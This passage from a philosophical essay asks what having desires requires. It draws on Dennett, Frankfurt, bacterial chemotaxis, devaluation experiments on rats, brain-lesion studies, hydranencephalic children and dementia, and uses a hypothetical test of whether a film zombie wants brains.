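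To predict a chess computer's move in this way, you first assume that the computer is rational. You then work out what it ought to believe, given the information it has, such as where the pieces stand and what each move would lead to, and what it ought to want, which is to win and therefore to keep its rook. Finally, you predict that it will do whatever best serves those desires in light of those beliefs. If it would lose the rook by taking your knight, you predict that it will leave the knight alone. Tracing the electricity through the circuits would give the same answer in principle, but nobody could do it in time for the next move.

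The same steps work for a thermostat, which turns on the boiler because it believes that the room is too cold and wants it warmer. Dennett grants it about half a dozen beliefs and fewer desires, though he admits that even this is too generous. The same device could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train, so nothing in it is specifically about heat. But if engineers gave it a way to see when people are shivering, enough geography to infer that Winnipeg is cold in December, and the ability to shop around for fuel, its inner states would become harder and harder to interpret as being about anything except heating that room. Dennett thinks there is "no magic moment" at which the machine begins to represent the world.

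On Dennett's view, a being has desires if we can reliably predict much of its behaviour from the intentional stance. He applies the stance to birds, spiders and even clams. A film zombie easily meets this standard. A zombie that falls into the same pit every night is not behaving rationally when it does so, but nobody is perfectly rational, and we can still use the stance to predict which way it will turn when it hears a voice.

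One possible objection to this view is that it implies everything has desires. A lectern, for example, behaves exactly as it should if it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. Dennett excludes the lectern because we learn nothing new about it by taking the stance. But an engineer can also predict a thermostat without the stance, and Robert Nozick imagined Martians so good at physics that they could predict us without it. By Dennett's test, we would then have desires from our own point of view but not from the Martians', which would be odd.

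Dennett's answer is that the Martians would be missing something. They could predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers as he phoned in an order for 500 shares of General Motors. But they wouldn't see that countless other movements, by countless other people, would have had the same effect on the market. In *Real Patterns* (1991), he makes this idea of a pattern more precise. Take a picture made of 900 dots, each black or white. Listing the dots one by one takes 900 bits of information. If most of the dots fall into regular black and white bars, one can state the rule for the bars and then list the exceptions. The picture contains a real pattern if

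bits for the rule + bits for the exceptions < 900

This is true whether or not anyone has noticed the pattern. Dennett's larger example is a chess computer built inside the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to one simple rule. Predicting its next move from the rule would require tracking trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps. Someone who treated it as a chess player could predict the move by working out which one was best. Dennett holds that beliefs and desires are real because they allow a much shorter description of a system's behaviour.

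So what a being desires doesn't depend merely on who is interpreting it, but Dennett accepts that there may not always be one right account of its desires. Two people might interpret a woman called Ella differently and predict her behaviour equally well over the years, even though one expects her to kill herself and the other doesn't. In his view, there need be no deeper fact about which of them is right about her desires. The same could be true of a zombie, since "it wants brains" and "it wants to kill people" predict much of the same behaviour. The zombie's response to a brain on a butcher's tray might show which description is right, but if no such test did, Dennett would say that there was no further fact about which it wanted.

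Jonathan Bennett, who is broadly sympathetic, suggests a stricter test for attributing desire. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, he observes that an animal seeks food in many different ways, in response to many different sights and smells, and that no single chemical explanation covers all of these cases and nothing else. Their common feature is that the animal wants food and does what it thinks will get it. By contrast, one short mechanical explanation covers everything a simple thermostat does, so attributing desires to it doesn't unify any cases that the mechanical explanation leaves separate.

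Stich, in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (1981), objects that Dennett has changed the subject. The stance assigns a being the desires it *ought* to have, but people want all sorts of things they ought not to. Stich describes a successful, healthy writer who wants to die, and a man who eats a chocolate bar although he knows it will give him a week of painful hives. An ideally rational agent would have neither desire. If "desire" means what the stance assigns, we can no longer describe these people as we ordinarily do. Stich adds that when a boy at a lemonade stand gives the wrong change, we assume he is bad at sums rather than search for strange beliefs that would make his behaviour rational.

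Dennett can reply that perfect rationality is only a starting point, to be revised as the evidence requires, and that odd or self-destructive desires need a special story. That answers part of the objection, but the more one revises, the less one's predictions depend on the assumption of rationality. The reply also matters for malice, because Dennett's list of basic desires includes survival, food, comfort and entertainment, but not wanting someone else to suffer. Someone who takes the intentional stance towards a thermostat need not disagree with someone who says that thermostats want nothing, since the first may mean only that the stance predicts what the thermostat does, and the second that it has no inner state of the right kind.

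### Frankfurt's wanton

A being can have desires without reflecting on them. Harry Frankfurt's essay "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971) calls a being a *wanton* if it has desires but does not care which of them moves it to act. Frankfurt counts all very young children and all non-human animals that have desires as wantons.

By Frankfurt's definition, persons have second-order volitions, which wantons lack. Someone has a second-order volition when they want a particular desire to be the one that actually moves them. *Frankfurt's Theory*, a set of university notes, gives the contrasting example of a psychologist who treats drug addicts and wants to know what craving a drug is like. She wants to have the craving, but she doesn't want it to make her take the drug, so her desire isn't a second-order volition.

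Frankfurt compares two addicts. One hates his addiction and struggles against it, and he feels defeated when he takes the drug. The other, a wanton, may also have conflicting desires, such as wanting the drug and wanting to save his money, but he does not care which one he acts on. Frankfurt allows that a wanton can reason well about how to get what it wants. The wanton addict might plan a clever burglary to pay for his next dose.

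Danny, the infected bridegroom in *Zombie Honeymoon*, resembles the unwilling addict because he wants to stop eating people and can't. The usual film zombie resembles the wanton, except that it plans much less. It differs from Danny in having no desire to stop, not in how much it wants to eat.

Frankfurt's distinction is about what makes someone a person, and it may fail even at that, since an adult who never cared which of her desires she acted on would still seem to be a person. It gives no reason to think that desire requires reflection. A wanton has desires by definition, and the idea of a wanton is coherent. Requiring reflection would also lead to a regress, because if a being could want food only by having a desire about that desire, it would need a third desire about the second, and so on, and it could never want anything. The definition also doesn't limit what a wanton can want. A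 wanton could want somebody to suffer, for no further reason, and not care whether it acted on that desire or on its hunger.

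## Reflexes, drives, preferences and desires in bacteria, worms and rats

Frankfurt's wantons have desires by definition, but we can't tell from the definition which creatures are wantons and which want nothing. One way to find out is to start with a very simple creature and compare it with more complicated ones. The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* swims towards sugar, and biologists know nearly every chemical step involved.

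### How a bacterium finds sugar

*E. coli* swims in straight runs that last about a second. Between runs it tumbles for about a tenth of a second, then sets off in a new, more or less random direction. It can't steer towards sugar, but it tumbles less often when the sugar concentration is rising, so its runs towards the sugar last longer than its runs away from it. Over many runs it drifts to where there is more sugar.

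Most bacteria are too small to compare the concentrations at the two ends of their bodies, according to *Design and Diversity in Bacterial Chemotaxis*, so they compare the present with the recent past. Krembel, Colin and Sourjik (2015), in *Importance of Multiple Methylation Sites in Escherichia coli Chemotaxis*, describe the chemistry, which has four main steps:

1. Sugar changes the shape of receptors at the cell's surface.
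2. In their new shape, the receptors hold back an enzyme called CheA, which normally attaches phosphate to a protein called CheY.
3. CheY makes the cell tumble only when it carries phosphate, so the cell now tumbles less and its runs get longer.
4. Over the next few seconds, another enzyme attaches small chemical tags, called methyl groups, to the receptors. The tags push the receptors back towards their original shape and so cancel the effect of the sugar. When sugar becomes scarcer, a different enzyme removes the tags.

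The tags work as a short memory because they reflect the sugar level from a few seconds ago. The cell's tumbling depends on how that level compares with the current one. The cell keeps running if the level has risen, and tumbles at its usual rate if the level is unchanged, however high it is. With some attractants, the cell responds to proportional change over a wide range of concentrations, so a rise from 10 units to 11 has about the same effect as a rise from 100 to 110.

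Krembel and colleagues tested how much depends on this memory by altering a receptor that has four places where a tag can attach. They made 16 versions, one for every combination of working and disabled places. Bacteria with all four places working spread about twice as far towards an attractive chemical as away from it, while bacteria with none spread equally far in both directions. The chemical resembled an amino acid, and the bacteria swam towards it because it acted on the receptor, even though they couldn't use it as food.

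On the simple action-based theory, the bacterium wants sugar because it is disposed to move towards it. On the function-based theory, it may want sugar too, since the system presumably evolved to feed the cell. But the four steps explain the runs and tumbles without reference to a goal. The tags arguably represent how much sugar there was a few seconds ago, but nothing in the cell seems to represent sugar as something to get. The chemistry keeps returning the cell to its usual rate of tumbling, not to a particular amount of sugar. Chemists have made self-propelled particles that also follow chemical gradients, and few people would say that the particles want to reach the highest concentration. If desiring something involves representing it as something to bring about, the bacterium probably has no desires.

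### Cells as agents

Biologists often say that a bacterium "seeks" sugar but add, if asked, that they don't mean it literally. Levin and Dennett (2020), in *Cognition all the way down*, think this caution has gone too far. They want biologists to treat cells, tissues and organisms as agents with agendas, even if the agents don't think. They believe behaviourists made a similar mistake by refusing to explain what people do by their hopes and plans, and they quote the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, who asked B. F. Skinner whether he thought we shouldn't anthropomorphise *people*.

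They also argue that goals are no longer mysterious. Engineers have been building machines that pursue targets and correct their own errors since the 1940s, so a biologist can talk of purposes without supposing anything supernatural. They contrast a mouse with a ball at the top of a hill. The shape of the hill is enough to predict where the ball will go, but predicting what the mouse will do requires knowing its goal.

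In a passage from their essay that Mind Matters (2020) quotes, Levin and Dennett rank agents by the scale of their goals. A single cell's goals are about the size of the cell, and it can remember and anticipate very little. Brains and ant colonies can pursue much larger goals. According to *The beginnings of purpose*, a blog post about the essay, Levin and Dennett caution that none of this makes cells conscious, and they think that a system can have goals without understanding them.

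Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025), in *Cognition all the way down 2.0*, propose to look for cognition by measuring how efficiently a living thing searches for solutions. *E. coli* would score well compared with a cell that tumbled at random, but the score would show only that the bacterium finds sugar quickly, which its chemistry already explains.

Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, answer Levin and Dennett by separating the question of whether a thing really has goals from the question of whether it helps to describe it as if it did. They are surprised that Dennett co-wrote the essay, since he had long justified talk of goals by its usefulness in prediction. They agree that such talk can be brief and can suggest how something might work, but warn that it can leave out important details, as it does with chemotaxis. Someone who knew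 only that *E. coli* seeks food would not expect it to pursue a chemical it can't eat.

Bourrat and Barron propose a thought experiment to decide which things could have goals. A thing is a candidate if it could be moved elsewhere in its normal environment and still survive and reproduce, without being put back in a particular position. A bacterium and a hive of bees pass. A human gene fails because it can't be copied without the right machinery around it, and most organs fail too. But Bourrat and Barron don't claim that every candidate has goals, and they leave open whether a bacterium in a gradient represents anything. The bacterium seems to fail Jonathan Bennett's stricter test for desire. A single mechanism accounts for all its swimming towards sugar, so saying that it also wants sugar doesn't unify behaviour that would otherwise need separate explanations.

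### Weighing food against danger

A hungry animal often has to put up with something unpleasant to get food. Psychologists call balancing such conflicting motives a motivational trade-off. Shevlin (2017), in *The Lower Bounds of Desire*, argues that trade-offs are a promising basis for attributing "basic" desires, which an animal might have through sensations such as hunger and thirst even without propositional attitudes. The idea is appealing because how much an animal will put up with for food seems to show how much it wants the food, and a simple reflex doesn't vary in this way.

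Brown and Birch (2025), in *When and why are motivational trade-offs evidence of sentience?*, describe an experiment in which Balasko and Cabanac made thirsty rats go through a tunnel to get a drink, varying the temperature of the tunnel and the sweetness of the drink. Each small increase in warmth or sweetness made the rats drink a little more, and sweetness still mattered to them when the tunnel was cold. The pattern was so regular that the experimenters could predict how much a rat would drink at a combination they had not yet tried.

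*Caenorhabditis elegans*, a tiny worm with only 302 neurons, makes trade-offs. Experimenters put a harmful barrier of copper or fructose between the worms and the source of an odour that usually means food. The worms are more likely to cross if the odour is stronger, if the barrier is weaker, or if they have not eaten for a few hours.

Biologists have traced how this happens. One or two pairs of neurons detect each chemical. The odour produces a forward signal and the fructose produces a backward signal, and sometimes another neuron adds the two. In a well-fed worm, a feedback loop strengthens the backward signal, and hunger suppresses that loop. Suppose the forward signal is 3 and the backward signal is 4 when the worm is well fed. The worm turns back, but if hunger lowers the backward signal to 2, it crosses the fructose.

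Brown and Birch ask whether trade-offs are evidence of sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, but much of what they say also applies to desire. They argue that a very simple circuit diagram explains the worm's whole trade-off. The odour attracts the worm directly, and there is no sign that the worm represents the food the odour usually comes from. Hunger changes the strength of a signal without the worm representing that it is short of food. Brown and Birch don't dismiss the worm for having few neurons, since even one neuron can be complicated inside.

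An even simpler mechanism can produce what looks like a sensible compromise. A parasitoid wasp, which lays its eggs in caterpillars or aphids, has to decide when to leave one patch of hosts and look for another. Some species seem to follow a fixed rule in which the chance of leaving depends on how many hosts the wasp has met there. The rule evolved to suit the advantages and disadvantages of staying, so the wasp doesn't need to weigh them itself.

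Hermit crabs and bumblebees make more complex trade-offs between harm and benefit. A small electric shock may drive a crab out of its shell, but it takes a higher voltage if the shell is a good one or the crab smells a predator. Crabs judge a shell by its size, weight, fit and colour, using sight, touch and memory. Gibbons and colleagues gave bumblebees a choice between feeders at room temperature and unpleasantly hot feeders. When both held equally sweet food, nearly all the bees avoided the heat, but most put up with it when the hot feeders held much sweeter food. They chose where to land before they could taste the food or feel the heat, so they must have relied on what they had learned. In a follow-up with only ten bees, the bees made the same choices even when all the feeders were empty.

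The objection to crediting the worm with desires is that its known circuit only adds up signals from chemicals touching its body. Any trade-off may look mechanical once somebody has traced its circuit, but if that were enough to rule out desire, neuroscience would gradually rule out everyone's desires. Even a complete wiring diagram of a bumblebee might well include states that represent feeders and how good they are.

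Shevlin could accept that the worm has very basic desires. Alternatively, one could count a trade-off as evidence of desire only when it depends on the animal representing what it might gain or lose. That seems the better choice, but then the trade-off is no longer what makes something a desire.

### Whether drives are enough

Even an animal that represents the world in some detail might not need to represent what it wants. The philosopher Kim Sterelny argues this in *Thought in a Hostile World* (2003), which Spurrett's *The Natural History of Desire* (2015) summarises and criticises. Sterelny starts with creatures that respond to a single cue. A cockroach runs when hairs on its head detect a gust of air, because gusts often come from a predator about to strike. Relying on one cue works well until another animal exploits it. Some predators, for example, imitate the flashes fireflies use to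 find mates, and eat the fireflies that arrive.

Sterelny thinks that animals in complicated or deceptive surroundings can benefit from combining several cues. A reed-warbler whose nest may contain a cuckoo's egg considers the egg's size, colour and shape, when it appeared, and whether there has been a cuckoo nearby. If an animal can also respond to the same information in different ways, it has something like beliefs, because its internal states track the world without being tied to one behaviour.

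Sterelny thinks desires are different because an animal's organs all benefit if it survives, so no part of its body would benefit from misleading signals. Evolution should therefore make signals of thirst or hunger clear and reliable. A drive can then make the animal drink when it is short of water, without the animal representing drinks as valuable. If two drives conflict, a built-in ranking can determine which one it acts on. Sterelny allows that humans, and perhaps a few other species, also have preferences that represent goals and let them plan, but thinks drives and other simple processes control much of human behaviour too.

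In *The Descent of Preferences* (2018), Spurrett replies partly by arguing that the body's signals are less reliable than Sterelny supposes. Artificial sweeteners set off receptors whose function is to detect digestible sugar. Most large animals have other organisms living inside them, which may gain by interfering with their hosts' signals. Even accurate signals can be hard to combine. The human nose has about eight cold receptors for every warm one, the cheeks have about four, and the lips have almost no cold receptors. No single receptor can therefore indicate whether a person should look for somewhere warmer.

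The more important part of the reply concerns choosing between actions. Moving, feeding, fighting and nesting take different amounts of energy and time, carry different dangers and bring different benefits. Suppose an antelope can drink at a pool where a lion sometimes hunts, or graze in a safe field some way off. Drinking is worth 8 to it now and the danger subtracts 5, while grazing is worth 6 and the walk subtracts 2. Grazing is better, by 4 to 3. After a hot afternoon, drinking may be worth 12, and then drinking is better, by 7 to 4. An animal whose thirst always outranked its hunger would go to the pool both times, and one whose fear always outranked its thirst might never drink there.

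Spurrett concludes that representing the value of actions on a common scale is worthwhile once an animal has many possible actions with varied downsides and returns. This holds only if the benefits outweigh the burden of the extra machinery, and Spurrett accepts that no real animal has complete and perfectly consistent preferences. A defender of Sterelny could add that a ranking of drives need not be rigid, since severe thirst could outrank mild fear. But the more finely the ranking responds to how thirsty the animal is and how near a predator is, the more it resembles a comparison of values.

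Schulz, in *The benefits of rule following* (2013), gives a different reason for desires to evolve. An animal that can consult an explicit rule about what to do may have much less to memorise than one that reacts by reflex, which has to store a separate response for each situation.

Preferences in Spurrett's sense require less than desires do. They need not be conscious or take part in reasoning, and many animals, including some insects, plausibly have them. They might have evolved before beliefs. In *The Priority of Preferences in the Evolution of Minds*, Spurrett points to computer programs that learn by trial and error which action is best in each situation. Some of these programs store a value for each action but no model of what the action leads to. Such a program prefers one action to another without representing the result as good, so a rat pressing a lever for food might be doing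 no more than that.

### Making the food worthless

In *Instrumental responding following reinforcer devaluation* (1981), Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained hungry rats with two kinds of food pellet. Pressing a lever produced one kind, while the other arrived whatever the rats did. Then, without letting the rats press the lever, the experimenters fed them one of the foods and injected them with lithium chloride to make them ill, until they refused to eat it. Some rats came to dislike the food that the lever had produced, and others came to dislike the other kind.

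Finally, the rats could press the lever again, but it no longer delivered food. If it had still delivered the disliked pellets, the rats could have learned from them to stop pressing. The rats that had come to dislike the lever's food pressed less than the rats that had come to dislike the free food. Illness alone can't explain the difference, since both groups had been ill.

The simplest explanation is that the rats had learned what the lever produced and combined this with how much they now liked the food. Suppose pressing had acquired a stored value of 5. The rats never pressed the lever while they were learning to dislike the food, so nothing could have lowered that value directly, and a rat relying on it would have kept pressing. A rat that represented the pellet, and now valued it at −2, could work out that pressing was no longer worthwhile before pressing again. Psychologists call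 behaviour that passes this test *goal-directed* and behaviour that fails it *habitual*.

The same rat can move from pressing a lever for the food to pressing it out of habit. In another study, in 1982, Adams rewarded some rats for 100 presses and others for 500 before making the food aversive. In the test, the rats with 100 rewarded presses pressed less than rats that still liked the food, while those with 500 pressed about as much. Long training doesn't always have this effect. Rats that learn two different actions for two different foods often remain sensitive to the value of each. But the 500-press rats kept pressing even though they would no longer eat the food, so persistence alone is not enough to infer a desire.

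### Whether hunger is a desire

Experimenters can change a food's value to a rat by making the food disgusting or by changing how hungry the rat is. But a rat that knows that a lever produces food doesn't always press it more when it gets hungry, as Bernard Balleine found in *Instrumental performance following a shift in primary motivation depends on incentive learning* (1992). He trained rats to press a lever for a food that was new to them, either while they were hungry or while they were full. Some of them also got to eat the food in the other state. He then put the rats in the other state and let them press the lever without giving them food.

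| State in training | Had the rat eaten this food in the other state? | State in the test | Effect of the change on pressing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | No | Hungry | Little or none |
| Full | Yes | Hungry | Pressed more |
| Hungry | No | Full | Little or none |
| Hungry | Yes | Full | Pressed less |

A rat that had only eaten the pellets when full didn't work harder for them the first time it was hungry. It had to eat them while hungry to learn how good they were in that state. Psychologists call this *incentive learning*. But hunger immediately made the same rats go more often to the tray where the food used to arrive, even if they had never eaten the food while hungry. Approaching a place associated with food seems to depend on a simpler kind of learning, which hunger can influence directly.

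In *Why Hunger is not a Desire*, Butlin (2017) argues from experiments on incentive learning that hunger is a drive, not a desire, because drives and desires influence action in different ways. A rat's desire for pellets makes it press the lever, while its hunger changes how rewarding pellets are, and so what the rat will want once it has eaten some. Butlin draws on an experiment in which Dickinson and G. R. Dawson trained hungry rats and then made them thirsty. The thirsty rats favoured the action that had earned them sugar water only if they had previously drunk it when thirsty.

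Matthen, in *Hunger, homeostasis, and desire*, holds that hunger is itself a desire to eat. Matthen imagines being hungry at one o'clock after having only coffee since seven. Noticing the hunger would normally be reason enough to eat, but someone absorbed in a difficult paper might not notice it, and someone due at a doctoral examination would notice it but decide to wait. Hunger therefore competes with other reasons, as desires do, rather than taking over as an addiction might. Similarly, a hungry dog will eat what is in its bowl unless something distracts it or its owner has trained it to wait, and it needn't know that food will restore its energy.

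Matthen also argues that hunger is not just a sensation or a signal that the body needs fuel. People can be hungry without stomach pangs, and they get hungry because it is lunchtime, because something smells delicious, or because they wrongly believe they ate little at their last meal. Hunger doesn't have to be a wish to stop being hungry, either. Matthen imagines a creature that is always hungry and eats constantly, although eating never reduces its hunger. Its hunger would still make it eat. Many film zombies seem to be like this creature.

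Matthen also thinks that hunger is a desire because it guides choice and learning in animals that move around. A barnacle can feed on whatever drifts past, but a moving animal has to choose between looking for food, hiding and sleeping, and has to learn where food is. On this view, eating when hungry is rewarding in itself, so a traveller who finds a good meal down an obscure street is more likely to go back there when hungry. Schroeder instead derives hunger from a more basic desire to keep the body's energy in balance. Matthen finds that hard to believe even of rats, since food rewards them well before it restores their blood sugar.

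Balleine's rats are a problem for Matthen's claim that hunger motivates eating and "nothing is needed to supplement it". If the rats wanted to eat, and knew that the lever produced food, they should have pressed it more as soon as they were hungry. Matthen could reply that hunger is a desire to eat, not a desire for every means of getting food. The hungry rats did visit the food tray more, and they would have eaten any pellets they found there. Matthen also describes an underived desire as a state that rewards whatever action satisfies it, so that the animal learns to repeat the action when it is in that state. A rat that has never eaten these pellets when hungry has not yet had that reward.

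This reply preserves the claim that hunger is a desire in one sense, but it gives up much of the connection between wanting something and doing what one knows will get it. So Butlin's distinction seems more useful for rats. It makes less practical difference for adult humans, who have eaten most familiar foods when hungry many times, so their hunger and their desire to eat those foods usually occur together. But the distinction matters for a zombie, because its hunger is obvious but its desires are not.

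### Testing a zombie

A zombie that shuffles towards a screaming crowd may be doing no more than the hungry rats did when they went to the food tray. To find out whether it wants brains, an experimenter would have to teach it something zombies don't already do. Suppose a caged zombie learns that pulling a chain drops a brain into the cage and that pushing a gate drops a heart. Once it does both about equally often, the experimenter takes it out of the cage and makes brains worthless to it, perhaps by lacing them with something that makes it sick. The experimenter then offers it a brain to check whether it turns away.

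The zombie then goes back to the cage, where the chain and gate still move but nothing drops. Here are some possible results, with invented numbers.

| | Chain pulls in ten minutes | Gate pushes in ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| At the end of training | 20 | 20 |
| In the test, if it acts from desire | 5 | 20 |
| In the test, if it acts from habit | 20 | 20 |
| In the test, if it is just unwell | 5 | 5 |

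The behaviour in the second row would show desire. The zombie would have to remember that pulling the chain brings brains, connect this with its new distaste for them, and leave the chain alone while still working for hearts. If it acted from habit, it would keep pulling the chain, although it would turn away from any brain that fell. It would gradually learn to stop only once brains started dropping again.

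The test would not work on every zombie. If nothing could spoil a zombie's appetite, it would never reach the last stage, and its steady pulling would not show whether it had desires. The zombie that falls into the same pit every night would presumably never learn to use the chain. A zombie that failed the test might still have desires, since the rats that had pressed 500 times would have failed too. The fairest time to test a zombie would be soon after it learned to pull the chain, before the pulling became a habit.

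## What desire survives when a brain is damaged

Film zombies have decayed brains, but the films rarely show which parts still work. Physiologists could be more exact by removing a known part of an animal's brain and observing what the animal still did.

### Sham rage

In the 1920s, Walter Cannon and Sydney Britton removed the cortex, the outer layer of the brain, from cats. According to Wikipedia's *Sham rage*, mild stimuli then made the cats behave as if they were extremely angry. Cats in this state hiss, claw, bite and arch their backs. Goltz had seen similar behavior in dogs in the nineteenth century. Routine handling was enough to provoke the dogs, according to *Cost-benefit analysis*, a review of research on fighting.

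Philip Bard looked for the structures responsible for rage by cutting through cats' brains at lower and lower levels. According to teaching notes from Columbia University, the cats still produced a coordinated rage response until a cut disconnected the posterior hypothalamus, the back part of a small region deep in the brain that helps regulate hunger and body temperature.

*Selected Principles of Pankseppian Affective Neuroscience* describes how Fernandez de Molina and Hunsperger later traced the circuit by electrically stimulating cats' brains. They could produce rage from the amygdala, the hypothalamus or the periaqueductal gray, an area of the midbrain. Rage from the amygdala depended on both of the lower areas, but the periaqueductal gray could produce rage without either of the higher ones. Cats with small injuries to the periaqueductal gray didn't even hiss when they met a dog.

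Experimenters called the rage "sham" partly because they thought the cats felt nothing. Robert Woodworth and Charles Sherrington had earlier removed the cortex from cats and described their growling and hissing as "pseudaffective reflexes". *Harvey Cushing and Sigmund Freud shaking hands*, a history of brain stimulation, quotes their view that "had the brain been present the feeling would have occurred". The rage also differed from an ordinary cat's. Harmless stimuli set it off, and it faded as soon as the stimulus stopped. The cats didn't direct it at anything, and some bit themselves.

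Many neuroscientists who study emotion now reject Woodworth and Sherrington's assumption that feeling requires a cortex. *Affect before diagnosis* (2026) treats Bard's cats as evidence that emotion arises below the cortex. It also describes a class in which the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp asked sixteen graduate students to watch two rats for half an hour and decide which one had no cortex. Twelve chose the wrong rat, mostly because the one without a cortex seemed more engaged and more inclined to explore. This result makes it hard to maintain that an animal without a cortex has only a few reflexes left. It can't show that the rat felt anything, however, and the rat had lost its cortex at three days old, so its brain had developed without one.

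The other reason for calling the rage sham has held up better and matters more for malice. Even if the cats were really angry, they don't seem to have been angry *at* anyone. A cat that bites itself is not trying to hurt somebody else, so rage can be real without including a desire to hurt others.

Something closer to a hostile desire may depend on the same region of the brain. *Ventromedial Hypothalamus and the Generation of Aggression* reports that male mice stop attacking other males when experimenters silence one small part of the hypothalamus. When experimenters activate it, the mice attack females and even inanimate objects. *Aggression Unleashed*, a 2024 review, links this area to seeking out fights as well as fighting. A mouse that seeks out a fight wants something, but wanting to fight is not the same as wanting the other mouse to suffer. These mice also had intact brains, so the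 findings don't show whether the desire to fight survives brain damage.

### Eating without a forebrain

Decerebrate rats have lost more than Bard's cats had. The surgeon cuts through the top of the midbrain, so the lower brain controls the body without the cortex, the hypothalamus or anything else in front of the cut. In the 1970s, Harvey Grill and Ralph Norgren studied how these rats respond to food.

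*Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* describes a test, first developed for human babies, that Grill and Norgren used on decerebrate rats. The experimenter puts a liquid into the rat's mouth through a tube and watches its face and paws. Normal rats stick out their tongues and lick their paws when they taste sugar, but gape and rub their chins when they taste bitter quinine. Grill and Norgren found that decerebrate rats reacted in much the same way. The decerebrate rats also swallowed sugar water when they had not eaten for some time and rejected it when full.

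But these rats didn't look for food and would starve with it beside them, so the experimenters had to feed them by tube. They also didn't learn to avoid a new taste when lithium chloride made them ill after it, as normal rats did in the devaluation tests. They would therefore fail such a test at the stage where rats learn to avoid the food.

This is a very clear case of a drive without a desire. Hunger changes what the rat does with food in its mouth, but nothing suggests that the rat represents food as something to get. On the pleasure-based theory, the rat might come closer to having a desire if its licking expresses enjoyment. Even then, it would enjoy sugar it was given but never try to get any.

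Rats that have lost only the cortex can do far more, including playing, mating and moving around purposefully. Rats that have lost the whole telencephalon, which includes the cortex and several structures beneath it, can still learn to avoid something unpleasant. So some of the machinery for wanting things probably lies between the midbrain and the cortex. That machinery may not be enough for desire in the stricter sense, since damage to one part of the frontal cortex can make a rat fail a devaluation test.

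### Children born almost without a cortex

Children with hydranencephaly lost most of the cortex before birth, often because of a stroke, and have fluid in its place. Doctors have routinely classified them as vegetative, meaning awake but unaware. Merker (2007), in *Consciousness without a cerebral cortex*, argues that this is a mistake and that the upper brainstem can support a simple form of consciousness.

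Merker joined an internet group for the children's families, read more than 26,000 of its messages, and spent a week with five of the families in 2004. The children smiled and laughed, and they fussed, cried or arched their backs when they disliked something. They preferred particular toys, tunes and videos. Some kicked at hanging trinkets to make a noise, or worked switches that turned on favourite toys, and looked pleased or excited when they did. In 1999, Alan Shewmon and colleagues had examined four such children and judged them all conscious. *When does consciousness arise?* (2026) adds that Shewmon saw children prefer certain music and respond differently to familiar people.

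The switches are better evidence of desire than the smiles. A decerebrate rat licks its paws when given sugar, but a child who works a switch has apparently learned to make something pleasant happen. However, Merker relies mainly on parents' messages and a week of observation, and he calls his account preliminary. Parents know their children well, but they may read more into a movement than a stranger would. An experimenter could run a devaluation test by waiting until the child tired of the toy, then checking whether the child still pressed the switch. Without such a test, it is hard to tell whether the child wants the toy or presses the switch out of habit.

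Several scientists who replied to Merker accepted that the children respond to their surroundings but doubted his conclusion about consciousness. Anton Coenen distinguished being awake, which requires only the brainstem, from having experiences, which he thought required the cortex and the thalamus, a structure beneath the cortex that relays signals to it. He suggested that if the children do have experiences, some of their remaining cortex may still be working. Daniel Collerton and Elaine Perry asked whether children with more remaining cortex were more conscious.

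Merker answers that these children usually hear better than they see, although they are more likely to have kept some visual cortex than any auditory cortex. Their good hearing is the stronger evidence, since damage to the optic nerve may explain their poor sight. Merker also mentions a girl whom the neurologist Gamper described in 1926, who smiled in a recognisably human way. An examination after her death found no nervous tissue above the thalamus, so leftover cortex can't have produced her smile, but a smile alone doesn't establish that she preferred anything.

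Sam Doesburg and Lawrence Ward object that box jellyfish hunt, mate and steer around obstacles, though Merker thinks they are unconscious. If jellyfish can do this without experience, perhaps the children can respond and show preferences without it too. Merker replies that behaviour alone never settles whether a creature is conscious, and that what counts is whether its brain has the right mechanism. That is a fair answer, but it means his case rests more on his theory of the brainstem than on what the children do. *Phenomenal Consciousness without Cerebral Cortex?*, a blog post, treats the children's preferences as well established and only their experience as doubtful. So if desire doesn't require experience, some of these children probably want their toys.

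### Wanting and valuing in dementia

Someone with dementia once had a full set of beliefs, plans and commitments, so their present desires can conflict with their earlier ones. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discusses this in *Life's Dominion* (1993) through the case of Margo, a woman with advanced dementia. A medical student who visited Margo described her as "one of the happiest people I have known" (recounted in Bae, *Interpreting and Improving Advanced Directives for Dementia Patients*, 2018). Dworkin asks us to imagine that, years earlier, she had signed a document refusing all treatment except palliative care if she developed dementia. Should doctors now treat her if she catches pneumonia?

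Dworkin thinks they should follow the document. He distinguishes experiential interests, such as enjoying lunch, from critical interests, which concern whether one's life is going well by one's own standards. In his view, Margo can still enjoy things but can no longer form critical interests, because she has lost her sense of her life as a whole. He thinks her earlier critical interests still count, so following the document is better for her and respects her autonomy.

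Rebecca Dresser, a legal scholar, replies that a patient's interests depend on what the patient can experience and care about now. Margo no longer cares about the dignity or independence the document was meant to protect, but she enjoys her days. Dresser also doubts that healthy people know enough about life with dementia to make binding decisions about it.

Jaworska (1999), in *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, disagrees with Dworkin about what patients have lost. She argues that many people with Alzheimer's disease can still value things, and that this is enough for critical interests. Valuing something is more than wanting it. Suppose a woman at a day centre wants cake and also wants to help the other patients. She might not mind losing her taste for cake, but if she values helping, she would think it a mistake or a loss to stop caring about it, and she may feel ashamed when she lets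 somebody down.

She can have this attitude without remembering much of her life. Alzheimer's disease tends to damage the hippocampus early, which makes it hard to remember recent events, but Jaworska argues that the parts of the brain most important for valuing often last longer. According to The Justice's *Who decides now?* (2025), Jaworska thinks patients can form new values as well as keep old ones. Patients may need support to act on these values. The woman at the day centre may be unable to work out how to help, but a carer can hand her the cups and point her towards the tables.

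Jaworska's argument supports respecting Margo's present wishes only if Margo still values something. If she merely enjoys her food and her days, she is closer to Frankfurt's wanton, and the disagreement between Dworkin and Dresser remains.

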